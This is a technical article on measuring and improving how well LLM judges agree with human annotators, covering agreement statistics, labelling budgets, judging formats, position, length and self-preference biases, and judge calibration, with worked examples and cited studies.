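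Cohen's kappa also compares only two raters. With three or more, a company can average it over all pairs of raters or use Fleiss's kappa, which extends the idea to a group. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha works with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with grading scales on which some grades are further apart than others. An item with only one label is left out because there is no second label to compare. For the first pair in the table, alpha is 0.34, almost the same as kappa. The difference between the two measures matters more in a large project where 20 people each label some of the answers.

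### What a single agreement figure can hide

A judge with a higher kappa can produce a less accurate benchmark score than one with a lower kappa. If A in the first pair of raters is the human consensus and B is the judge, their 12 disagreements cancel out, so the judge's 90% pass rate matches the human pass rate exactly even though its kappa is only 0.33.

Suppose another judge is too lenient. The human consensus passes 78 of 100 answers, and the judge passes those and 12 more. Agreement is again 88%, and kappa is 0.57, but the judge's pass rate is 90% when the true rate is 78%. Its sensitivity, the share of human-failed answers that it also fails, is only 45% (10 out of 22). Its specificity, the share of human-passed answers that it also passes, is 100%. Reporting both sensitivity and specificity would show that the judge is too lenient.

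Correlation can hide the same problem on a numerical scale. If people score four answers as 2, 3, 4 and 3 and the judge scores them as 3, 4, 5 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, although each of the judge's scores is one point too high. If an answer needs 4 points to pass, people pass one of the four and the judge passes three.

In *FinReasoning*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used two LLM judges to score financial research writing. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.94, but one judge was systematically stricter. The researchers therefore advise using the scores to rank models, not to measure absolute quality. A constant difference between judges doesn't change the ranking, but it could change whether a model meets a company's fixed minimum score.

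Zhu and colleagues also had two financial experts review 10% of the judged samples. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.79 on one task and 0.76 on another, which the team takes as support for the LLM judges. These figures show that experts can apply the criteria consistently, but a direct comparison between the judges and the experts is needed to show that the judges apply them in the same way.

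Pooling different kinds of work can be even more misleading. Suppose people pass 95% of the answers in one application and 5% in another of the same size. A judge that ignores the answers and passes a random 95% in the first application and a random 5% in the second will have a kappa of 0 in each. Over both applications combined, its kappa is 0.81, entirely because the applications have different pass rates. A company should therefore calculate agreement separately for each stratum it plans to report and each model it wants to compare.

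### How many labels does the company need?

The next table gives approximate 95% margins of error for the two pairs of raters, assuming that the items are independent.

| Labelled items | Agreement of 88% | Kappa of 0.33 (90% pass) | Kappa of 0.76 (50% pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±9 points | ±0.41 | ±0.18 |
| 200 | ±4.5 points | ±0.21 | ±0.09 |
| 1,000 | ±2.0 points | ±0.09 | ±0.04 |

Fifty items are enough to find flaws in the guidelines, but not to establish whether kappa is above 0.61. For a margin of 0.1, the company would need about 160 items if half the answers pass and about 850 if 90% pass. Measuring kappa separately for four task types would take four times as many items. With three annotators per item, even the smaller total would require more than 1,900 labels.

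Sensitivity is even harder to measure because it depends only on the failures. A sample of 50 answers with a 90% pass rate contains about five failures. If the judge catches four of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%.

When a statistic has a complicated formula, a company can estimate its 95% confidence interval by bootstrapping. It randomly draws items from the labelled set, with replacement, until the new set is the same size as the original, keeping all of each item's labels together. It then recalculates the statistic. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Chrome for Developers suggests ten repetitions, which can reveal a very unstable score but are too few to locate the ends of a 95% interval.

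#### Using the judge's verdicts to choose what people check

Some of the judge's verdicts may be much less reliable than others, so the company can reduce the number of human labels it needs by sampling each verdict separately, as its own stratum. Suppose the judge passes 90% of answers and fails 10%, and that 2% of the passes and 40% of the fails are wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%.

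To measure that rate to within 2 points, the company would need about 525 labels from a simple random sample. Stratifying by the judge's verdict and sampling in proportion would reduce this to 400. Neyman allocation, which samples the less predictable stratum at a higher rate, would reduce it to about 295, with 28% of them from answers that the judge failed. The company would then have to weight the results, because the strata were sampled at different rates.

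Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues tested this idea on search results in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*. Three language models had graded how relevant documents were to queries, and human grades already existed for comparison. The procedure repeatedly picks a stratum with probability proportional to its size, reveals the human grade for a random item from it and updates the estimate. It stops when the 95% margin of error falls to 0.05.

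The paper reports reductions of up to 85% in the number of human labels, with the average falling from 824 to 115 in the best case. The strata in that case combined the model's grade with the probability the model assigned to it, so a company can use this method only if its judge provides such probabilities. With the grade alone, the largest reduction was 76%, and reductions on another collection were between 12% and 29%.

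These savings apply to the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's grade and the human one, which for pass-or-fail verdicts is the disagreement rate. The savings for kappa were at most about 20%, and on one collection stratified sampling needed more labels than simple random sampling. For one model, the number of labels rose from 1,298 to 1,782 with three strata and 3,025 with two. Merlo and colleagues attribute this to very uneven strata, since the models had graded over 85% of that collection as irrelevant.

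Stopping as soon as the margin is small enough may also end the labeling too early, because the formula estimates a stratum's variance as zero if its first few labels reveal no mistakes. The estimates in the experiments were close to the true values on average over ten runs, but that average does not show how often a single run would be misleading. A minimum number of labels per stratum, such as 30, would reduce the risk.

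### Could the judge replace an annotator?

Kappa doesn't tell a company whether the judge is good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge directly with individual human annotators. Their test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the annotator left out.
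3. Let ρ_judge be the proportion of items on which the judge does at least as well as that annotator, and ρ_human the proportion on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_judge is significantly greater than ρ_human − ε. The allowance ε reflects the fact that a judge costs less than a person.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins at least half of the comparisons.

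Suppose the first and second annotators pass a reply about a kettle, the third fails it, and the judge passes it. If we leave out the third annotator, the judge agrees with both of the others and the third annotator agrees with neither, so the judge does better. If we leave out the first, the judge and the first annotator each agree with one of the remaining two, so they tie.

The choice of ε can determine whether the judge passes. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose that, over 100 items, the judge does better than the annotator on 5, worse on 15 and equally well on 80. Then ρ_judge is 0.85 and ρ_human is 0.95. If the results are the same for all three annotators, the judge passes with an ε of 0.2 and fails with an ε of 0.1. A company should therefore choose ε before seeing the results, and should not treat a pass as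 proof that the judge is as accurate as its experts.

The study tested six language models on ten datasets. With basic prompts, none passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbot conversations. GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time, slightly more than the 66% agreement between pairs of experts, but won none of the test's comparisons. The small sample of 120 items may be part of the reason. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed for features involving colour but struggled with shape, which is another reason to check each criterion separately.

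A judge can look good when it is compared with weak annotators. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report agreement among the annotators, and to use a smaller ε and more items when that agreement is low. Passing the test also shows only that the judge could replace one annotator. A company usually wants it to replace the whole panel, but different people's mistakes partly cancel out, while a single judge will make the same kind of mistake throughout the benchmark.

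#### When many people label a few items each

In large projects, different people often label different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier test as requiring the same annotators for every item. The earlier test's formulas do allow annotators to skip items, but each annotator must label enough items for a separate statistical test.

Their version drops that requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each and replaces one of the three with the judge's label. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panels with alpha for the human ones. By default, replacing the label may increase disagreement (1 minus alpha) by at most 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so the mixed alpha may fall to 0.56. The judge passes if at least 95% of the resamples stay within this limit.

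With a standard step-by-step prompt, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. About 100 items were often enough for the test. One image dataset had known correct answers, so the test itself could be checked. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human annotators, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

The test is unreliable when people hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when the human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of human preferences between generated outputs had an alpha below 0.2. A company that relies on pairwise judging should check its annotators' agreement before running the test.

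### When more than one label is defensible

All the statistics so far assume that each annotator chooses one label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loses information when an annotator thinks several labels are reasonable. It calls the set of those labels the annotator's response set.

Suppose 100 annotators judge whether a blunt reply is courteous, and 70 pass it while 30 fail it. Each annotator may have thought that only the label they chose was reasonable, or all 100 may have thought that either label was reasonable and 30 happened to choose "fail". The recorded labels are the same in both cases. But if the company wants to block any reply for which at least half of the annotators consider "fail" a reasonable label, it should block this one only in the second case.

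LLM judges also have to pick one label when both seem acceptable, and they may pick differently from people. Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a judge that had chosen the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. On a task about the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 10% to 53% across judges. Whether two raters give the same label therefore doesn't always show whether they have the same view of an answer.

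Ranking judges by their agreement with the usual forced-choice labels can lead a company to pick the wrong one. On a toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first by this method and Mistral Small ranked second to last, but Mistral Small was the best at reproducing human filtering decisions based on response sets. Across 11 tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen using forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

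The datasets in these experiments contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets, using a range of assumptions about what else people would have accepted. They based these assumptions on how the language models behaved. The 31% is a possible loss from using the usual method, not a typical one. One forced-choice measure, which compares the full spread of human labels with the judge's, did nearly as well as response sets as long as fewer than about 20% to 30% of people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one.

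The simplest remedy is to tell annotators what to do when they can't decide between labels. The shop could add a third label for replies that can reasonably be read both ways, then decide for itself how to count them. If that isn't possible, it can ask annotators to mark every label they find reasonable, though this takes more effort. A company that already has single labels can collect both a single label and every reasonable label for about 100 items, then use them to adjust the comparison.

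Omar and colleagues say their main alternative annotator test suits cases where the company needs one label per item and wants to preserve what annotators have in common. The test is reasonable for checking a complaint category, because the software needs a single answer. For courtesy or tone, the company should first find out whether the annotators disagree about the reply or about how to use the labels.

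### A check from a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes using a language model with web access as a judge to look for factual errors in answers to prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic. The judge extracted claims from the answers. People independently assessed whether those claims were correct, and they agreed with the judge 75% of the time.

OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the judge tended to identify more real errors than the people did. This check is useful because it treats the human labels as fallible, but it cannot reveal errors that both the judge and the people missed. The people also assessed only claims that the judge had extracted, so the 75% does not cover any claims the judge overlooked.

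The card's account of the check omits the number of claims, the agreement among the human annotators, and the share of claims that the judge and the annotators each marked as false. Kappa depends heavily on that share. At 75% agreement, kappa would be 0.50 if the judge and the annotators each marked half of the claims as false, but only 0.22 if they each marked 20% as false.

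## Which way of judging agrees best with people?

How often an LLM judge agrees with people depends partly on the judging format. T-Tech began with pairwise judging for every task in its in-house Arena, then compared other formats with its annotators' verdicts and found that the best format depended on the task.

### Four formats

The table sketches a prompt in each format for the shop's kettle request.

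| Format | Prompt sketch | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | "Rate this reply from 1 to 5 for courtesy and clarity. Return only the number." | Gives the same score to replies of different quality |
| Pairwise judging | "Here are the customer's message and two replies. Which is better, A or B? You may answer 'tie'." | Favours a reply for its position or length |
| Comparison with a gold answer | "The correct category is 'damaged goods'. Does this answer give the same category?" | Rejects a good answer that differs from the gold one |
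| Checklist | "Mark each criterion pass or fail. 1: The reply states the refund amount. 2: It explains what happens next." | Accepts a criterion that the reply only partly meets, and ignores anything not on the list |

A judge that scores answers one at a time must apply the same standard to each without another answer to compare it to. Judges often give the same few scores. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that whole-number scores tied in 27% of comparisons between coding agents' attempts at the same task.

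Their solution averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose the judge gives one reply a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another reply a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3. The judge would print 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.9. With 20 score levels, this method raised the judge's accuracy at telling successful attempts from failed ones from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging over three separate criteria gave 78.3% accuracy, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of them. The judge saw both attempts in one prompt and scored each, so these results combine single-score and pairwise judging.

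In pairwise judging, the judge only has to pick the better of two answers, so it doesn't need a fixed standard. But the better answer may still be poor. The prompt also has to specify when a tie is acceptable. One prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) allows ties only for responses that are "truly indistinguishable".

Neither single scores nor pairwise judging always agrees better with people. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) converts single scores into pairwise verdicts to compare the two formats directly, and finds no significant difference overall. Many models gave every reply the same score, so every pair was a tie and kappa was zero. Models that varied their scores could do better with single scores. For one measure of coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B had a kappa of 0.35 with single scores and 0.25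 with pairwise judging.

Comparing outputs with a gold answer suits tasks with one right answer, such as choosing a complaint category. It is harder when an answer has several parts. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that a judge marking a student's solution against a reference must also handle missing steps and partial credit.

A checklist breaks a broad question into smaller ones and shows why an answer failed. But someone has to write the criteria for each request and decide how to combine the results. If no criterion covers courtesy, a rude reply can meet them all.

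### T-Tech's comparison

T-Tech compared the judge's verdict on each pair of responses with the majority vote of its three annotators. The judge, the open model DeepSeek-V3-0324, evaluated every pair twice, once in each order, and T-Tech averaged the two verdicts. Tsymboi and colleagues repeated this three times and report the average kappa.

With one pairwise prompt for all tasks, the kappa between the judge and the annotators was 0.62. The reasons for disagreement varied by task, so T-Tech chose a format for each task type. It switched to comparison with gold answers for classification and information extraction. It kept pairwise comparison for summarisation and content generation, but added a checklist for each request.

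Another model, Kimi-K2.5, wrote the checklists, which cover instruction following, completeness, factual correctness and formatting. T-Tech calls a criterion objective if it comes from the fixed prompt template, and subjective if it comes from the parts that vary. In the kettle example, the 80-word limit is objective, while "the reply acknowledges that the kettle arrived broken" is subjective.

The team tested four methods on these tasks:

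- Pairwise judging without a checklist.
- The checklist as guidance. The judge reads the criteria but gives only one verdict, on which answer is better.
- Per-criterion grading with a fixed rule. The judge marks both answers on every criterion. An answer that fails any objective criterion loses, and the subjective criteria decide only if neither answer has failed an objective one.
- Per-criterion grading with an overall verdict. The judge marks every criterion and then chooses the better answer itself.

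The table gives the kappa between the judge and the annotators.

| Method | Summarisation | Content generation |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Checklist as guidance | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Per-criterion grading, fixed rule | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Per-criterion grading, overall verdict | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Per-criterion grading with an overall verdict was the best method for content generation by a wide margin, but on summaries it did worse than judging without a checklist. A company that tested the methods on only one of these tasks could easily choose the wrong method for the other.

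Using the best method for each task raised kappa from 0.57 to 0.72 on the two open-ended tasks combined and from 0.63 to 0.88 on classification and extraction. Over all four tasks, kappa reached 0.85.

### Do the checklists contain what people care about?

The judge might disagree with people because the checklist leaves out something they value, or because the judge applies the criteria badly. To find out which, T-Tech had each annotator mark the criteria and give a separate overall verdict. The team then applied the fixed rule to the annotators' marks, without using a language model, and took a majority vote of the results.

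The reconstructed verdicts agreed closely with the annotators' consensus, with a kappa of 0.85 for summarisation and 0.87 for content generation. With the objective criteria alone, kappa fell to 0.72 and 0.49, so the subjective criteria are needed for close agreement, especially in content generation.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the checklists agree with people, because the same annotators marked the criteria and gave the overall verdicts. An annotator who has just failed a reply on two criteria may feel obliged to prefer the other reply. Having one group mark the criteria and another give the overall verdicts would be a stronger test.

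The fixed rule seems to have done badly with the judge mostly because of how the judge marked the criteria. On summaries, the same rule gave a kappa of 0.85 using the annotators' marks and 0.53 using the judge's.

Under the rule, one such mistake on an objective criterion can decide the comparison. If a good answer meets six objective criteria and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it on each, the judge will eliminate more than a quarter of such answers, assuming the errors are independent. A judge that gives its own overall verdict can give less weight to a doubtful failure, which may be why that method did better on both tasks.

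### How much of the gain is real?

Kappa rose from 0.63 to 0.88 on classification and extraction, but the two values measure agreement on different questions, as Tsymboi and colleagues acknowledge. Under the first method, the judge and the annotators said which of two answers was better, while under the second they said whether an answer was correct according to the gold answer.

Suppose two models both return "damaged goods", and one adds a short explanation. People may disagree about which output is better, but they will all agree that both models chose the correct category. Asking whether each category is correct, instead of which output is better, can therefore raise agreement even if the judge is no more capable.

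The second question is still more useful for software that needs the right category. To find out whether the gold answer also makes the judge more accurate, T-Tech could have people mark answers as correct or incorrect, then compare the judge's accuracy with and without the gold answer.

Giving the judge and the annotators the same gold answer can also hide errors. If the gold category is wrong, both may reject a correct answer, and this will count as agreement in kappa.

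The overall kappa is an average weighted by the number of samples, and the published figures imply that classification and extraction have about five-sixths of the weight. They account for about 0.21 of the 0.23 gain. If their kappa had stayed at 0.63, the overall kappa would have risen from 0.62 to just under 0.65.

The comparison is fairer on the two open-ended tasks because the question stayed the same, but choosing the best of several methods inflates the result. If four methods all have a true kappa of 0.60 and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.05, the highest of the four measurements will average about 0.65. The inflation is smaller when all the methods use the same pairs, as T-Tech's did, because their errors tend to be correlated.

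A company can avoid this by choosing the method on one part of its labels and reporting kappa on the rest. Tsymboi and colleagues do not mention holding out labels or say how many pairs were labelled. Averaging over three runs reduces the judge's randomness, but it doesn't correct for an unusual sample of pairs.

The 0.30 gain on content generation is probably too large to result from this selection. The 0.07 gain on summarisation is less certain. The weights also imply that only about one in 18 labels came from content generation, so its kappa of 0.79 may be quite imprecise.

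### How well do judges apply a checklist?

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 judges on single checklist items. Each of the 2,458 items in their benchmark, RuVerBench, pairs one criterion with either a research report or the full record of a coding agent's work. The reports average 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words) and the coding records average 49,400.

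Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. The team then rechecked the disagreements to settle the final labels.

The next table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge or annotators | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
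| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Hired annotators | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Internal annotators | 93.6% | 86.2% |

The best LLM judges score close to people on research reports. On coding records, GPT-5.4 scores higher than the internal annotators but five points lower than the hired ones. The human scores are slightly inflated because wherever these two groups agreed, their answer became the final label.

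Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of error. Judges sometimes accepted partial evidence, for example by passing "your refund is on its way" when the criterion required the reply to state the amount. They also added requirements of their own, such as failing a reply for not apologising when the criterion asked only for an explanation of the next step.

Even strong judges made different mistakes. GPT-5.4 was too strict on coding records, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient. On research reports, GPT-5.4 tended to be lenient as well. The three models' errors overlapped on average by only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding records, so a panel of different judges could correct many of them. Repeated votes by one judge also helped, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

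The number of criteria in each prompt also matters. On coding records, every model tested lost accuracy when it had to check four or five criteria at once, often by more than ten points. On the shorter research reports, the effects were small and mixed. T-Tech put the whole checklist into one prompt, which may partly explain why per-criterion grading did poorly on summaries. Grading each criterion in a separate prompt would be a simple way to test this, but it would require many more calls to the judge.

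RuVerBench leaves out criteria that are ambiguous or depend on personal preference, so its results apply better to a criterion like "the reply states the refund amount" than to one like "the reply is courteous".

### Position bias

T-Tech judged each pair in both orders because LLM judges can favour an answer for where it appears in the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured this with four judges and summaries of 200 news articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs, so swapping the order changed which summary won.

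The favoured position was usually the one next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first, in both orders, for 52% of pairs. When the article came after them, the model did this for 7% of pairs and more often favoured the second summary. A company that rearranges its prompt can therefore reverse the bias without noticing.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the answer in each position almost exactly half the time, whereas Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable of the judges tested for consistency, with a test-retest score of 0.992, so a judge that gives the same verdict every time may be repeating the same bias.

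The same model's position bias can also differ greatly between tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured one position by only 4 points on MT-Bench. On a set of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict changed with the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first in only one.

Averaging the verdicts from both orders cancels a constant preference for one position, but it also loses information because every reversed pair becomes a tie. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the order changed in a test of four open model families. Verdicts decided by coin flip would reverse only half the time, so random noise alone cannot explain this.

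These ties make models look more alike. Suppose model A gives the better answer to 70% of requests, and the judge picks the better answer in 45% of pairs and picks by position in the other 55%. After averaging, A's score is 0.45 × 70% + 0.55 × 50% = 59%. The ranking is still right, but A's lead over an even split has shrunk from 20 points to 9. A report should therefore give the reversal rate along with the averaged score.

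In Zarei and colleagues' basic pairwise test, letting the judge call a tie made verdicts less consistent in six of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout. Having the judge write an analysis of both summaries on each criterion before choosing a winner or a tie worked better. Compared with per-criterion judging with neither the analysis nor the tie option, this produced 44% to 65% less disagreement between verdicts when the order of the summaries was swapped.

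But the judges chose a winner far less often. They picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and called a tie both times in 51% to 67%. The study had no human labels, so it doesn't show whether people would also have called these ties. In T-Tech's results, grading criteria separately lowered agreement with people on summaries, which is a reason for caution.

A judge that gives single scores from a list can also favour a score because of its place in the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds such biases across six judges and four datasets. A company can measure the bias and average it out by running the judge repeatedly and changing the order of the scores, so that each score appears equally often in each place.

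### Length bias

In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. The team then had every model revise its summaries to about 10% of the article's length. The average length difference between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

The original 74% may not all have been bias, because a longer summary can contain more useful information. Revising the summaries also changed their content, which is acceptable in an experiment about judges, but a company normally wants to score the answers its users would receive.

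Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (at most 0.011 for any of their 21 judges), whereas Zarei and colleagues measured about 0.25 before limiting length. Both studies included GPT-4o-mini, so newer judges cannot fully explain the difference. The studies also used different tasks and prompts, and Norman and colleagues warn against applying their result to other prompts.

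In T-Tech's own experiments, answer length alone did not determine the in-house Arena score. One stage of general training raised the score from 66.0 to 70.7 as the average answer grew from 259 to 286 tokens. Another version of that stage, with a different reward model, produced answers averaging 362 tokens but scored only 68.6. Length could still have influenced close comparisons.

A company can check for length bias by comparing a model's win rate on pairs of answers of similar length with its win rate on all pairs. If the model's lead disappears when the answers are of similar length, people should read some of its longer winning answers to see whether the extra text is useful.

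### Family preference

A judge may also favour answers from its own model family. This is hard to measure, because when a Qwen judge prefers Qwen's answers, those answers may actually be better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared the judges on one family's answers at a time. No judge in their study assessed its own answers.

Answers from Qwen models received 62.0% of the Qwen judge's support and an average of 54.4% from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi models, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families instead would have made the Qwen judge look biased by 16 points and the Yi judge look unbiased, because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

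The preference hardly changed when the researchers controlled for human judgments of the same answers. It was much weaker when they controlled for how predictable the text was to each judge. Judges may therefore prefer answers that resemble what they would write, although this analysis cannot prove the cause.

Judges can still favor their own outputs when they grade with checklists. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that programs could check, so they knew when a judge was wrong. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. That ratio compares two small error rates, since GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed models'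 scores by up to 10 points.

Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was much stronger in pairwise judging than with single scores or checklists. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

Other studies find the effect only in some models, or not at all. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports it for GPT and Claude judges but not for Llama or Mistral. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) finds no family preference in Llama, Qwen3 or Sarvam-M after accounting for human scores. A company therefore can't assume that its judge has or lacks this bias.

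The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a family that isn't among the candidates, as T-Tech did. Its main judge is a DeepSeek model, whereas T-pro-2.1 and Qwen3-235B both belong to the Qwen family. If the candidates come from many families, the company can use a panel of judges that represents each family equally. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of the panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel.

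### Does the result hold with another judge?

Tsymboi and colleagues had three more models score the same stored answers for the in-house Arena, so any difference in the scores comes from the judges.

| Model | DeepSeek-V3 (main judge) | GLM-4.6 | Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-pro-2.1 | 69.57 | 68.18 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| T-pro-2.1 without internal data | 66.80 | 66.24 | 60.4 | 58.7 |
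| Qwen3-235B | 65.83 | 67.85 | 63.4 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.49 | 62.67 | 59.1 | 53.8 |
| T-Pro-2.0 | 57.46 | 60.59 | 59.0 | 47.3 |

T-pro-2.1 ranks first under all four judges, as Tsymboi and colleagues emphasise, but its lead over Qwen3-235B is 3.7 points under the main judge and only 0.3 to 0.6 points under the others. The version trained without internal data scores higher than Qwen3-235B under two judges and lower under the other two. Qwen3-32B scores higher than T-Pro-2.0 under all four judges, by 0.1 to 6.5 points.

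A lead of 0.3 to 0.6 points is very small for this benchmark. When T-Tech built five versions of its model by the same method from slightly different training checkpoints, their scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 points. So a different choice of checkpoint could have put Qwen3-235B first under some of the judges. The four first places are also not independent confirmations, because every judge scored the same answers to the same requests.

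The main judge might still be the one that measures the lead correctly. T-Tech used DeepSeek-V3 to test how well its judging methods agree with annotators. Similar tests of the other three judges would show which judge deserves the most trust, and might also show that another judge works better with a different format.

A judge's results on other benchmarks are a poor substitute for such a test. Norman and colleagues ranked Llama 3.3 70B fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which measures whether judges recognise correct answers. An organisation that needs both abilities should test candidate judges on its own labels for each task.

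The table also shows that scores from different judges are not interchangeable. T-pro-2.1 scores almost 11 points lower for the same answers when DeepSeek-V3.1 replaces DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. A company that changes its judge should therefore rescore its older models' stored answers before comparing those models with a new one.

The size of the lead matters less to T-Tech's decision because T-pro-2.1 costs 2.8 to 3.9 times less per token to run than Qwen3-235B. The company has good reason to prefer it even if the two models are equally good.

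## How is a judge calibrated, and how are its remaining errors corrected?

"Calibration" has three meanings in work on LLM judges. It can mean revising a judge until its verdicts match human labels. It can also mean making the judge's stated confidence match its accuracy, so that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The third meaning is correcting the score computed from the verdicts without changing the judge. Tsymboi and colleagues use the first meaning. They checked their judges against human annotators and revised them, but they do not describe any correction of the final scores.

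### Revising the judge

For the courtesy of the kettle replies, the revision might go like this:

1. Support staff label 300 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the engineer puts 150 of them aside.
2. She runs the judge on the other 150 and compares its verdicts with the labels.
3. She reads every disagreement and looks for its cause. The judge may be failing replies that don't apologise, although the guidelines don't ask for an apology. Some of the labels may also be wrong.
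4. She changes the prompt, the model or its settings, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until she finds nothing more to fix.
5. She runs the finished judge once on the 150 replies she put aside, and reports the agreement on those.

The last step is needed because a prompt can overfit the replies it was revised on. A line such as "do not fail a reply for offering a voucher" may settle one disagreement and improve nothing else. If the engineer revises the prompt again after seeing the final result, she needs new labels for the next test. The number of unseen labels also limits how precise the result is. With 150 labels, 95% agreement has a confidence interval of roughly 90% to 98%.

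T-Tech followed a similar process for SmartSearch, its wiki search test. One judge looks for the gold answer's claims, and its first version agreed with human annotators 85% of the time. After studying the errors, the team rewrote the prompt, replaced the judge model with another from the Qwen family, and set the temperature to 0, which makes the model always choose its most likely next token. It also added a small repetition penalty because the judge's output sometimes got stuck in a loop. Agreement rose to 95%. The judges that check citations reached 92%.

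The errors fell from 15 in 100 to 5 in 100, but the team reports only the combined effect of its changes, so another company can't tell which ones to copy. Tsymboi and colleagues also don't say whether the 95% was measured on labels the team had not used for the revision.

Splitting a judge's broad question into smaller steps can make it more accurate. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) describes judges at the job site Indeed that check statements written by a language model, such as "the candidate has 5 years of Python experience", against a résumé or job posting. The original prompt contained one broad question. The revision, still a single prompt, has the judge list the claims, check each one against the source, and then give a verdict. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 88.1% on whether statements were attributed correctly and from 79.2% to 89.2% on whether skills were relevant. It hardly changed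 on whether the text promised too much (95.8% to 96.0%). Smaller steps seem to help most when the judge has to look up evidence.

#### Should a judge be stricter than people?

A judge can be calibrated to be at least as strict as human labels, rather than to match them. *Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 279 forecasting tasks in which an agent has to find useful evidence among misleading documents. Language models wrote the documents, and a separate judge checked each stage of the pipeline. The researchers labelled a subset of outputs from every stage, then revised each judge's prompt until the judge was at least as strict as the human labels. When a judge rejected an output, the pipeline generated another until one passed.

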